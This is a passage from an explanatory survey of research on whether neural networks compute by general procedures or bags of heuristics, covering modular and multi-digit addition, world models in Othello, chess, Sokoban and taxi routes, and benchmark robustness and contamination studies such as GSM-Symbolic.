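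Even on modular addition, networks do not all learn the same method. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the rotation method the Clock and reports that a network with a simpler form of attention learned a different method, the Pizza. The Pizza method takes the midpoint between two numbers on the circle instead of adding their angles. On a clock face, the midpoint between 10 and 3 is at 15°, close to the centre, and doubling the angle gives 30°, or 1. The midpoint between 4 and 9, which also add to 1, is on the same line through the centre but on the other side, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on.

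The Pizza method fails when two numbers are directly opposite each other. On a clock face, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, so the midpoint can't distinguish a sum of 8 from a sum of 10. Zhong and colleagues trained their networks on addition modulo 59, where no two numbers are exactly opposite but some come close. When they restricted the Pizza network to one circle, it got 33 per cent of sums right. With three circles, it got 91 per cent, because each circle is unreliable for different pairs of numbers.

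A method can therefore be nearly always right even when its parts are usually wrong. Each circle in the Pizza algorithm fails on particular pairs of numbers, so removing one should harm some sums more than others, as in Llama3-8B. This selective damage shows that the parts have limited roles, but it doesn't rule out an overall procedure.

### Circles and digits in language models

Language models trained on general text also seem to place numbers on circles. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B add numbers below 100. They found that these models represent each number as a point on a kind of helix, which combines a straight line with several circles. The position along the line reflects the number's size. The circles repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, so a number's position on the 10-number circle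 gives its final digit.

To add 47 and 38 on the circle that repeats every 10, a model would add 252° and 288° to get 540°, which is one and a half turns. The half turn represents a final digit of 5. On the circle that repeats every 100, the angles 169.2° and 136.8° add to 306°, the position of 85. Neighbouring numbers are 36° apart on the first circle but only 3.6° apart on the second, so noise is much more likely to blur the rough size than the final digit. A model does best by using both circles.

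To test whether GPT-J uses the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the model's real activity for a number with the values the helix formula predicted. This restored the right answer's score about 86 per cent as effectively as the real activity did. They concluded that the middle layers build a helix for the sum and later layers turn it into an answer.

"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" reports that the step combining the helices for the two addends into one could not be isolated, and a bag of heuristics might perform it. The paper also suggests that rotation may be only one of several methods the models use. GPT-J's representation of numbers changes abruptly at 100, so its method may not carry over to larger numbers, whereas we would expect a fully general procedure to do so.

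Other studies also find that models work out different parts of an answer separately. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, examined the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku. According to the summary in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), the model uses one path to estimate the rough size of an answer and another to find its last digit. The 500 heuristics for sums below 100 showed the same division. *Modular Arithmetic* itself reports interventions on many models which suggest that separate groups of neurons produce the digits in different positions. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) adds that a model may represent a carry as a graded quantity, which it rounds imprecisely, rather than as a simple yes or no.

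### Longer numbers and mixed units

Column addition works the same way for numbers of any length. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, tested whether Gemma-2-2b, a small open model from Google, also adds the same way at every length. They covered every combination of lengths from one to eight digits and measured how much each attention component contributed. The patterns fell into three groups: sums of two numbers of the same length, sums in which one number had a single digit, and all other sums. The model was also more accurate when the longer number came first, although the order does not change the sum.

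Sun and colleagues conclude that the model switches between methods. This is plausible, but the evidence is preliminary. They examined only attention components, which mainly moved information in Llama3-8B, and did not identify the methods. A model that adds digits in the same way every time may still need to collect them from different places when the numbers have different lengths.

The evidence for heuristics is clearer in a task that combines numbers with units. Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, tested seven versions of the open models Qwen3 and Olmo-3 on questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" The models did well when the quantities were far apart and much worse when they were close.

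To compare two quantities in different units, a model could convert both to the same unit, or it could combine two rough cues, which number is larger and which unit is larger. These cues conflict for 110 cm and 1.2 m, because the first has the larger number and the second has the larger unit. The researchers measured how strongly one of the models, Qwen3-4B-Base, preferred one answer to the other, and tested how well each method predicted that preference. For metric lengths, the true difference explained 69 per cent of the variation and the two cues explained 82 per cent. For quantities within a factor of about 1.6 of each other, the true difference explained 2 per cent and the cues explained 76 per cent. This gap is partly due to the narrow range of true differences in that group, but interventions on the model's internal activity also supported the cues as the better explanation.

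A model can compare any two lengths correctly using separate cues for number and unit, if it adds the exact differences on a logarithmic scale. When comparing 110 cm with 1.2 m in base-10 logarithms, 110 exceeds 1.2 by 1.96, while a centimetre falls short of a metre by 2. The sum is −0.04, so 1.2 m is larger. The method becomes a heuristic only when the model ignores the exact sizes of these differences and uses little more than their direction.

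### Bag of heuristics or procedure?

Earlier studies that found algorithms and those that found heuristics may partly be describing the same thing at different levels, although *Addition in Four Movements* (2025) sorts them into two camps. Nikankin and colleagues studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, as did Kantamneni and Tegmark. If a neuron responds whenever a sum ends in 5, Nikankin's team would call it a heuristic about the final digit, while Kantamneni and Tegmark could say that it responds to a position on the circle that repeats every 10.

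In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues similarly propose that the Clock and the Pizza in the small networks are two versions of one abstract procedure, just as two programs can carry out the same search while storing their data differently. In this procedure, each neuron marks a set of candidate answers, and the network outputs the answer the sets have in common.

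The procedure resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about identifying a number from its remainders. Suppose a number from 0 to 90 leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The numbers that meet the first condition are 3, 10, 17 and so on, and those that meet the second are 10, 23, 36 and so on. Only 10 meets both. The networks do this approximately, using sets without sharp boundaries. Individually, their neurons look like heuristics, much like the separate rules "between 80 and 88" and "ends in 5" that together picked out 85.

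A computation can therefore be a bag of heuristics at the level of neurons and a procedure at the level of the whole network. Generalisation depends on whether the heuristics together cover every case. In the modular networks they do, since a short formula describes nearly all the neurons and the network gets almost every unseen pair right. McCracken and colleagues also found that the number of frequencies grew only with the logarithm of the modulus, so a far larger modulus needed only a few more frequencies. However, each network works only for the modulus it learned.

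No one has found a comparably complete formula for arithmetic in a language model, though the helix comes closest. When Kantamneni and Tegmark used it to approximate GPT-J's most important neurons, GPT-J kept about three quarters of the performance it had with the neurons' real activity. The rest could come from further heuristics or from a pattern they did not identify. The evidence so far suggests that these models combine overlapping estimates that are well organised for familiar numbers but are not a fully general method.

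### What researchers can recognise

Simple rules are the easiest to find, so researchers may overestimate their importance. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that their list contains only heuristics that people can recognise. They also examined neurons one at a time, which makes a pattern spread over hundreds of them hard to notice. The neurons they could not match to a heuristic showed no pattern that people could clearly identify, but might still have been part of a method.

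Researchers knew that networks could learn modular multiplication, but they overlooked the procedure the networks used. They looked for circles in the networks' activity and found a confusing mixture of every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) argues that they had arranged the numbers in the wrong order. Modulo 7, for example, the order should be 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, where each number is three times the one before. Because 6 is three places after 1, multiplying by 6 means moving three places round the circle. Moving three places from 2 gives 5, which is the remainder when 2 × 6 = 12 is divided by 7. With the numbers in this kind of order, the network's activity became simple, and its method turned out to be addition on a circle.

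Researchers have also disagreed about whether it makes sense to study single neurons, because the standard view for years was that a typical neuron mixes unrelated concepts. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged this view in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). He estimated that about nine in ten neurons in one open language model have one main function, if a neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (November 2026), Anthropic researchers reported that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at the same time.

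These findings make it more reasonable to give individual neurons labels such as "answers between 150 and 180", but they do not favour the rule view over the algorithm view. Most neurons in the network that Nanda and colleagues studied were also specialised, each handling a single frequency, yet together they carried out a general procedure.

The language models in these studies are well behind the leading models at the end of 2026. GPT-J dates from 2021 and Pythia from 2023. The largest open model that Nikankin and colleagues examined was Llama3-70B, from 2024, and Claude 3.5 Haiku was one of Anthropic's smaller models of that year. Qwen3 and Olmo-3 are newer, but the versions that Sasaki and colleagues tested had at most 32 billion weights. The experiments also concern answers that a model gives immediately. Current leading models can write out their working or run a program, so they can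 use column addition even if their immediate answers rely on heuristics.

Researchers may not be able to fully explain how those larger models calculate any time soon. In December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team was moving away from trying to explain networks completely, because this had proven difficult, and towards safety work with nearer benefits.

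## What has been found inside models that play games and plan routes

Games suit this kind of research because the researcher knows the exact position at every moment and can compare it with the network's internal activity. Researchers often test whether networks have world models, but the phrase can refer to three different findings. A network may encode the state of a game, so that a probe can read the position from its activity. It may use what it encodes, so that changing the encoded position changes its moves to match. It may also have a compact rule for updating the state, meaning one short procedure that computes the next position from any position and move. A bag of heuristics could encode a board and use that encoding, so only the compact rule would be evidence of a general procedure.

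### A board recovered from lists of moves

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap one or more opposing discs in a straight line between itself and another disc of the same colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. For *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained an eight-layer transformer on lists of moves from 20 million computer-generated games. The lists gave only the names of the squares played, without describing the board, players or colours. The moves were random but legal, so the network could learn the rules but no strategy.

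On games it had not seen, the network's top-ranked move was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, against 93 per cent for an untrained network. To test whether it had memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that began at C5, one of the four possible openings. That removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate was still only 0.02 per cent. The network therefore can't have relied on memorised sequences, but it could still have used rules about parts of the board, because different sequences can lead to the same position.

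The researchers then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which only take weighted sums of the activity, misclassified at least 20 per cent of squares. Probes with an extra layer misclassified as few as 1.7 per cent, compared with about 26 per cent on an untrained network.

Mitchell was unimpressed at first because such a powerful probe might compute the board itself from traces of the move list. The high error on the untrained network partly answers this objection, since that network also preserves some information about the moves. The interventions answer it better. Li and colleagues adjusted the network's activity until the probe's output showed one disc changed, then compared the moves the network predicted with the legal moves on the altered board. The network averaged 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 without the adjustment. It did just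 as well on altered boards that no legal game could produce.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that linear probes work after all if discs are labelled "mine" for the player about to move and "yours" for the opponent, rather than black and white. Accuracy rose from about 75 per cent to as much as 99.6 per cent. A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "yours" and White is to move. No weighted sum of ownership and turn gives the right colour in all four cases, so a linear probe for colour will fail on a network that stores ownership.

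The simpler encoding also made it easier to intervene. To flip a disc, Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activity at every layer, and the errors fell from 2.72 per position to 0.10. Mitchell and some collaborators tried and failed to refute these findings, and Mitchell now accepts that the network encodes the board and uses that encoding.

### Many local rules

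Neither study showed how the network computes the board. In 2024, students in a training programme Nanda had set up looked at single neurons and, as Mitchell reports, found many separate rules about small parts of the board. Under one rule, if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, then B4, C4 and D4 count as that player's discs.

This rule is often right, because a disc at A4 and another at D4 would trap the two discs between them. But it doesn't check D4. If D4 is empty, the player must have trapped discs in some other direction, so the rule gives the wrong answer for D4 and perhaps for the other two squares, and other neurons have to outweigh it. The students conjectured that the network combines many such rules and has no short algorithm for working out the board.

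This finding matters so much because Mitchell requires a world model to be causal, abstract or compressed, and easy to use for the tasks at hand. The Othello network meets the first condition, but a large set of rules about particular squares seems to fail the second, which is why Mitchell compares it to Ptolemy's epicycles. Researchers who ask only whether the network represents the board and relies on that representation can accept all the students' findings and still say that the network has a world model.

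The local rules are weaker evidence against the algorithm view than they seem. A person follows a game by updating the board after each move, but Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need up to 60 layers to do that in a single pass, and this one has eight. It must combine evidence about many moves at once, and even a well-organised method for doing so would consist of many local tests run in parallel. The question for the algorithm view is whether these tests follow a single pattern that repeats across the board. The rule about A4 suggests that they may not, since a systematic test for trapped discs would have checked D4.

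Nanda and colleagues also found signs that the network used more than one method to find legal moves. From about the middle of the game, it sometimes computed all the legal moves correctly at an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common towards the end. Most empty squares are legal moves late in a game, so simpler cues may be enough to identify them. But altering the encoded board still changed the network's moves in these positions, so it apparently used both the board and the simpler cues.

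### Other models and other rules

Later studies make it unlikely that the encoded board was an accident of one network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different designs on the game. After training on the full set of about 20 million games, every model chose an illegal next move less than 0.1 per cent of the time, and the models' internal representations of the game were very similar. When the models had to produce two moves in a row, errors rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent, far more than if each move had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of error. After training on 2 million games, between 8 and 17 per cent of single moves were still illegal. The rules of Othello fit in a short paragraph, so a learner that readily found compact rules should not have needed so many examples.

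In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained transformers on two games at once. In one variant of Othello, only the outermost two trapped discs in a line change colour, so the same list of moves can produce a different board than in the standard game. A probe trained on one game could be used to edit the network's internal representation of the board in the other almost as well as that game's own probe, so the network had not built two separate systems.

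A small circuit in the network's middle layers handled the conflict between the two games' rules. Chawla and colleagues took openings that were legal in both games and looked at the next moves that were legal in only one. Of the probability the network assigned to those moves, 48 per cent went to moves legal in standard Othello. Steering the circuit one way raised that share to 68 per cent, and steering it the other way reduced it to 1 per cent.

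In another experiment, the second game was ordinary Othello with the names of the squares scrambled. The directions that encoded the two boards looked unrelated, but after a single rotation their similarity was 0.98, where 1 means identical. Randomly shuffled directions reached 0.68 after the same treatment. The network had therefore learned a representation of the board that did not depend on the names of the squares, which partly meets Mitchell's demand for abstraction. The study doesn't show that the network updates this shared representation by a compact rule.

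### Looking ahead in chess

Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built on a neural network, normally combines its network with a search program that tries out lines of play. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the network without the search program, so that it sees one position and chooses a move in a single pass. They collected about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black's pawn has to capture it, and White's rook gives checkmate on h4.

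If the network looks ahead, its activity at h4 should affect its choice of move before White has moved the knight. Jenner and colleagues tested this by replacing the activity at one square with activity from a slightly altered position. In the tenth of 15 layers, replacing the activity at the square of White's second move reduced the odds of the right first move by an amount equivalent to a fall in probability from 50 to 13 per cent. The altered square and the square of White's first move also had large effects, as we would expect with or without look-ahead. The most important of the other 61 squares had a smaller average effect, equivalent to a fall from 50 to about 37 per cent.

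They also found an attention component that copies information from the square of the later move to the square of the earlier one. Cutting this one link, out of 4,096 in that component, had a larger effect than cutting the other 4,095 together. A probe correctly identified the square of White's second move in 92 per cent of puzzles, compared with 15 per cent for a randomly initialised network.

These findings would also fit a network that had learned patterns several moves long. Giving up a knight to open a path for a rook is a common tactic, and the network might store the whole sequence as one rule. Information about h4 would then be part of that rule, and damaging it would make the network's answer worse, even though the network had not worked out the sequence move by move.

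Two findings count against the simplest form of this reading because they point to reusable parts, which a store of fixed sequences would not need. First, the network has dozens of attention components that follow the moves of a knight, bishop or rook from any square. Blocking those for the piece that would make the later move, so that the network could not use them to trace that move's effects, sharply reduced the odds of the right answer in 60 per cent of puzzles. Second, Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, reports that the network processes information up to seven moves ahead, uses similar mechanisms at different distances, and considers more than one line of play.

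But Cruz also found that look-ahead varies greatly with the position, as we would expect if it depended partly on familiar patterns. Jenner and colleagues chose puzzles that were hard for a weaker network, but these may still have resembled positions in the training data. They also did not identify the exact algorithm. The evidence therefore supports look-ahead built from reusable parts in some positions, but not a general search procedure.

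### When heuristics overrule the right move

Leela's network may not play the right move even when look-ahead finds it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) converted the activity after each layer into a choice of move. They collected 8,648 puzzles in which the choice at a middle layer was the winning move but the final output was a different one. Signs of look-ahead remained in these puzzles, though they were somewhat weaker. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87 per cent of the puzzles, and the network usually played a quiet move instead.

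Sandmann and colleagues suspected that late layers favour safe play. When they weakened this preference by steering the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of the puzzles it had "forgotten". On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129. The training method would have rewarded the winning moves, so a badly chosen goal does not explain the failures. More likely, a habit that helps in ordinary games carries over to positions where it is wrong.

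The full network plays far better than any of its earlier layers would alone, so the late layers are not simply a fault. But the study shows that a network can contain both a procedure and heuristics that override it, so finding a procedure inside a model is not enough to predict its behaviour.

### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small maze but cannot pull them, so one bad push can make a level impossible. Several teams have studied a network that learned the game from rewards alone, with no built-in model of how boxes move. Its three layers run three times before each step. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) showed that the network forms plans internally and that altering them steers its play.

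In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) could predict the direction of box pushes about 50 steps ahead from the network's internal activations, with over 90 per cent accuracy. When they gave the network extra time before its first move, its plans became longer and more accurate, and it solved more levels. The network had also learned to pace in circles before a push it could not undo, which gave it more time to plan. A network that relied on a fixed stock of patterns would not obviously benefit from more time. The researchers found no sign that the network compared complete plans by their value, but they had low confidence in that result.

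A later study of the same network, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), comes closest to finding a compact rule. It found that parts of the network's activity form maps of the level, each for one direction. High activity at a square on the "right" map means a box there will go right. Small grids of weights then extend the path. If a box goes right from one square, they activate the next square to the right.

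The network builds paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they meet. Walls produce negative activity, which the same weights pass back along a path to erase its last few steps. If two paths compete for a box, the stronger suppresses the weaker. When the researchers erased the stored contents of the 59 maps that hold paths, the success rate fell by 57.6 per cent. Erasing 37 maps that hold other information reduced it by 10.5 per cent.

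This is much more like column addition than like the rule about A4, because the network applies the same few steps at every square and repeats them on their own results. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 levels, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after the researchers multiplied the extension weights by 1.4. The need for this adjustment suggests that training had tuned the rule's strength to short paths.

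The network's success is partly due to its designers, who chose an architecture that applies the same weights at every square and runs its layers repeatedly, so training had to find the rule only once. The Othello transformer had no loop and had to learn about each square separately. The contrast between the two networks may therefore have as much to do with their design as with any general tendency of training.

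### A street map and the law of gravity

Researchers can also test whether a model's behaviour fits any coherent world. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models' turns were almost always possible, and their routes usually reached the destination.

The researchers then compared pairs of routes to the same destination. If both routes have reached the same junction, a model that tracks its position should accept exactly the same continuations after each, but if they have reached different junctions, it should accept at least one continuation after one route that it rejects after the other. The models did badly on these tests, although they were nearly perfect when judged one turn at a time. The map implied by one model's directions contained streets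 that do not exist, some of which would have to pass over others.

When a model trained on shortest routes had a 1 per cent chance of being forced into a detour at each turn, its success rate fell from almost 100 per cent to about two thirds. At that rate, a third of 40-turn journeys would include at least one detour, so a single detour may have been enough to make most of those journeys fail. Models trained on random routes handled detours much better. Shortest routes contain no examples of recovering from a wrong turn, so this result supports the argument that varied training data stops models from relying on shortcut rules.

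A network trained on random Othello games did very well on the same test, but one trained on championship games did not. A network could do well without learning a compact rule, since a large enough set of local rules could also track every position consistently.

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested what a model builds on when it learns something new. They gave a trained model a small amount of further training on a related task and checked whether it extended the examples as it would if it had learned the underlying laws. One transformer had learned to predict the paths of planets in simulated solar systems very accurately. By Newton's law, the force between two bodies is

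F = Gm₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. When the researchers trained the model further to predict forces, its predictions did not follow this law. The formulas that fitted them best made no physical sense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

In Andreas's scheme, this model resembles an orrery more than a simulator that includes gravity. Kepler could predict orbits from their shapes decades before Newton explained them, and the model's original task never required it to calculate a force, which makes the result less surprising. The result still shows that a model can make excellent predictions without having a general law, contrary to the strong form of Sutskever's argument.

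### What counts as a world model

Chawla and colleagues use "world model" for any internal representation from which the state can be reconstructed, and treat a model of how the state changes as separate. The Othello network clearly has a world model by that definition, but may not have one by Mitchell's. Much of the dispute disappears if we ask separately whether the network encodes the state, uses that encoding and updates it.

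| Study | Encodes a state or plan | Uses it | Has a compact rule for updating it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, Othello | Yes | Yes | Not tested |
| Nanda and colleagues, Othello | Yes | Yes, with shortcuts late in the game | Not shown |
| Student follow-up, Othello | Yes | Yes | Many local rules found instead |
| Yuan and Søgaard, Othello | Yes | Not shown by their comparison of models | Not shown |
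| Chawla and colleagues, Othello variants | Yes, in a form the games share | Yes | Not shown |
| Jenner and colleagues, chess | Yes, future moves | Yes, in selected puzzles | Reusable parts, but no full procedure |
| Cruz, chess | Yes, up to seven moves ahead | Yes, depending on the position | Similar mechanisms at different distances |
| Sandmann and colleagues, chess | Yes | Yes, but late layers may overrule it | Not shown |
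| *Interpreting Emergent Planning*, Sokoban | Yes | Yes | Not shown |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024, Sokoban | Yes | Yes | Not shown |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025, Sokoban | Yes | Yes | Yes, for much of the planning |
| Vafa and colleagues, 2024, taxi routes | Not coherently | Not tested directly | No |
| Vafa and colleagues, 2025, orbits | Predicts positions | Not tested by intervention | No sign of Newton's law |

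Nearly all these networks were small and learned a single task, so the findings may be weak evidence about large general models. A leading language model was trained on many textbooks that state Newton's law, and it can write a program to apply it. It can also build a model of a new system in words, as GPT-6 Astra did when it wrote down the mechanics of unfamiliar games for itself. The failures on taxi routes and orbits don't show that such a model would fail in the same way, nor do the successes in Othello and Sokoban show that it has a coherent internal model of anything as complicated as a city or an economy.

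## Whether performance survives changes that should not matter

Replacing "Ann" with "Priya" in a question about stamps should not affect whether a model answers correctly. Researchers can change such details and compare scores to learn something about how a model works, even without access to its internal activity.

If the sceptical version of the rule view is right, accuracy should fall whenever a change makes a question less like the training data, even if the question is no harder. If the algorithm view is right, a model with a general procedure should do equally well with any names or wording, and should do worse with new numbers only if they make the sums harder. The general-intelligence view is more relevant to changes in a task's own rules, such as counting in nines instead of tens. A generally intelligent system should be able to adapt to those, though it may need time to think.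 The ambitious version of the rule view leads to no clear prediction about small changes, because a large enough stock of rules might cover them all.

### New names and numbers

The best-known test starts from GSM8K, a public set of about 8,500 school mathematics problems. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 of these into templates with blanks for names and numbers, then filled in each template 50 times to get 5,000 new questions. They tested 25 models, which wrote out their reasoning before answering.

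Another version of the test adds a fact that should not affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

| Model (all from 2024) | Original 100 questions, % right | New names and numbers, % right | Extra fact added, % right |
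|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74 | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 95 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names affected performance less than changing the numbers. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were imitating steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically. Those models are now old, and critics have since found other explanations for much of the drop in performance.

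### How to read a drop

Suppose a model gets 65 per cent of one set of questions right and 60 per cent of another. The standard error of the difference, which is roughly how much it would vary by chance, is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

where p₁ and p₂ are the proportions right and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions. With 100 independent questions in each set, the standard error is about 7 points, so a fall of 5 points is well within chance. With 5,000 in each set it is about 1 point, and the same fall is almost certainly real.

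GSM-Symbolic compares 5,000 new questions with only 100 originals, which gives a standard error of nearly 5 points at these scores. Writing more new questions would barely reduce this error, because almost all of it comes from the originals. Mirzadeh and colleagues used a significance test that treated the score on the originals as exact, so most of the falls looked significant. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations*, allowed for uncertainty in both scores and found no significant change in 21 of the 25 models. Of the other four, one had improved. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under these critics' assumptions.

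A test with 100 originals can easily miss a fall of 5 points, so this doesn't show that nothing changed. Comparing each new question with its original is more sensitive, because some questions are hard in every version. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, accounted for this in 20 of the open models and found a significant change in eight.

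Pairing the questions also lets us count the answers that changed. In *Reasoning, Code, or Both?*, Kutakh (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model from late 2025, 1,000 pairs of original and altered questions. Accuracy fell from 97.9 to 96.6 per cent, as 18 right answers became wrong and 5 wrong answers became right. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about once in 100 tests. If we treated the two sets as unrelated, the fall would be less than two standard errors and we might dismiss it. But the 1,000 pairs came from at most 100 original questions, so a few awkward templates could account for much of the difference.

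Some newer tests make it easy to mistake chance for fragility. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) uses 677 question pairs with new names or reformatted numbers, such as "5 dollars" for "$5", and counts a "flip" whenever a right answer becomes wrong. Occasional random errors will also produce flips, so the count is weak evidence of fragility unless we also know how many wrong answers became right.

*Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (November 2026) starts with problems that a model always solves. It labels the model's success "spurious" if accuracy falls by 25 points or more on any of seven kinds of rewrite. Most of these only change details such as names or wording, or add typing errors, but one adds a contradiction that the model should notice. Taking the worst of seven results makes large falls likely even by chance. Suppose a model solves a problem 90 per cent of the time however the problem is written.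 With four attempts at each kind of rewrite, there is a 95 per cent chance that at least one kind will show a fall that large. With 16 attempts at each, the chance is still 39 per cent.

### Harder sums

Even a real fall in score may only mean that the new questions are harder. In Mirzadeh and colleagues' example template, one number ranges from 100 to 500, but in the original question it is 62. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that, compared with more suitable numbers, this range would lower Phi-3.5-mini's score on the template by 4.5 points through arithmetic errors alone. The model's score across all the templates fell by 5.9 points.

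Długosz and colleagues confirmed that the new questions generally had larger numbers. When they allowed for this, the change in performance was no longer significant in four of the eight models. Another model, phi-2, did about equally well on old and new questions when it wrote a short program and left the calculation to a computer, so its weakness was apparently in arithmetic. Only two models seemed to rely purely on learned patterns. All 20 models had fewer than 30 billion weights.

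These results make it less likely that the models misread the altered questions, but they are consistent with the rule view, because we would expect models to do worse on larger numbers if their rules covered only certain ranges.

Changing a number can also change the problem itself, as *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) points out. If 12 sweets to be shared equally among four children become 13, there is a remainder to deal with. Other changes make the task harder by adding a step. In *Executable Counterfactuals* (2025), GPT-4o's accuracy on school mathematics fell from 93 to 69 per cent when it first had to infer something the question left unstated. That fall may not involve surface features, since the extra step could account for it.

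### Facts that may matter after all

The largest falls in GSM-Symbolic came from the added facts, but some of those facts might reasonably affect the answer. Someone who mentions that five kiwis are small may want us to leave them out of the count. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* tested this explanation in March 2026. Apple, where most of the original researchers worked, had not released these questions, so the new study had Claude Opus 4.6 write 945 replacements. GPT-5.5 judged only 117 of the added facts to be irrelevant. One rejected fact was that a review had changed three of a basketball player's baskets from three points to two, which could change the player's total.

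On the full set, accuracy fell by about as much as in 2024. On the 117 questions that passed, it fell by at most 2 points for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and none of these falls was distinguishable from zero. The test used the version of GPT-4o available when GSM-Symbolic came out, so better models can't explain the smaller fall. Much of the original fall probably came from ambiguous questions.

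A language model chose the 117 questions, however, and it may have favoured facts that such models easily ignore. Claude Opus kept 36 per cent of the questions and GPT-5.5 kept 12 per cent, although the fall in performance was indistinguishable from zero with either selection. Some of the original mistakes are also hard to excuse. One question asked what Liam should pay now for school supplies and mentioned that prices were 10 per cent lower last year. The correct answer was $291, but o1-preview subtracted 10 per cent and answered $261.90.

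The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026) includes a fairer test item, which asks for Jessica's age, gives enough information about Jessica and Claire to work it out, and adds a fact about the age of Claire's father. The father's age doesn't affect the answer on any sensible reading of the question.

### One puzzle, four sets of numbers

If a model scores very differently on equally hard versions of a question, the cause is probably a surface feature. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a puzzle called "Alice in Wonderland". It gives the numbers of Alice's brothers and sisters and asks how many sisters her brother has. If Alice has three brothers and six sisters, the answer is seven, because Alice is also his sister.

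Four versions of the puzzle differed only in their numbers, none of which was above seven. In 60 attempts at each, a 2023 release of GPT-4 solved one version almost every time and another almost never. Chance can't explain the gap, since the standard error of such a difference is at most 9 percentage points. Trouble with arithmetic can't explain it either, because models that failed the puzzle did well when asked for the total number of girls, which has the same answer. This is strong evidence that GPT-4's success depended on the particular numbers, though four versions are too few to show what about those numbers mattered.

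Models trained to reason did better on average, but many still had scores that varied between versions of the same problem. DeepSeek-R1 scored 97 per cent on MATH-500, a set of much harder mathematics problems, but 59 per cent on a variant of the Alice puzzle that concerns friends. OpenAI's o1-preview and o3-mini varied much less and averaged above 70 per cent on this and two harder variants.

### Contamination

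Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, a month after the Alice puzzle appeared online, and solved it almost every time. But it did far worse on a very similar puzzle about Alice and Bob that was not yet public. Nezhurina and colleagues suspected contamination, meaning that the Alice puzzle had been in Claude's training data. They tested whether contamination could produce this pattern by training Llama 3.1 8B on examples of the Alice puzzle, which it had almost always failed before. The model became nearly perfect on most versions but still did badly on the puzzle about Alice and Bob. Contamination could therefore explain Claude's results, though the experiment doesn't establish that it was the cause.

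Suppose a model can solve 70 per cent of new questions and has memorised the answers to a fifth of a test. It should score 76 per cent on the test and 70 per cent on an altered version. The fall would show that the first score was too high, but the model would still be generalising on the altered questions. Likewise, Gemma2-9b-it scored 87 per cent on the original questions and 79 per cent on versions with new names and numbers. Whatever caused the fall, a lookup table of the original questions would score far below 79 per cent on the new versions.

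Researchers have three main ways to control for contamination:

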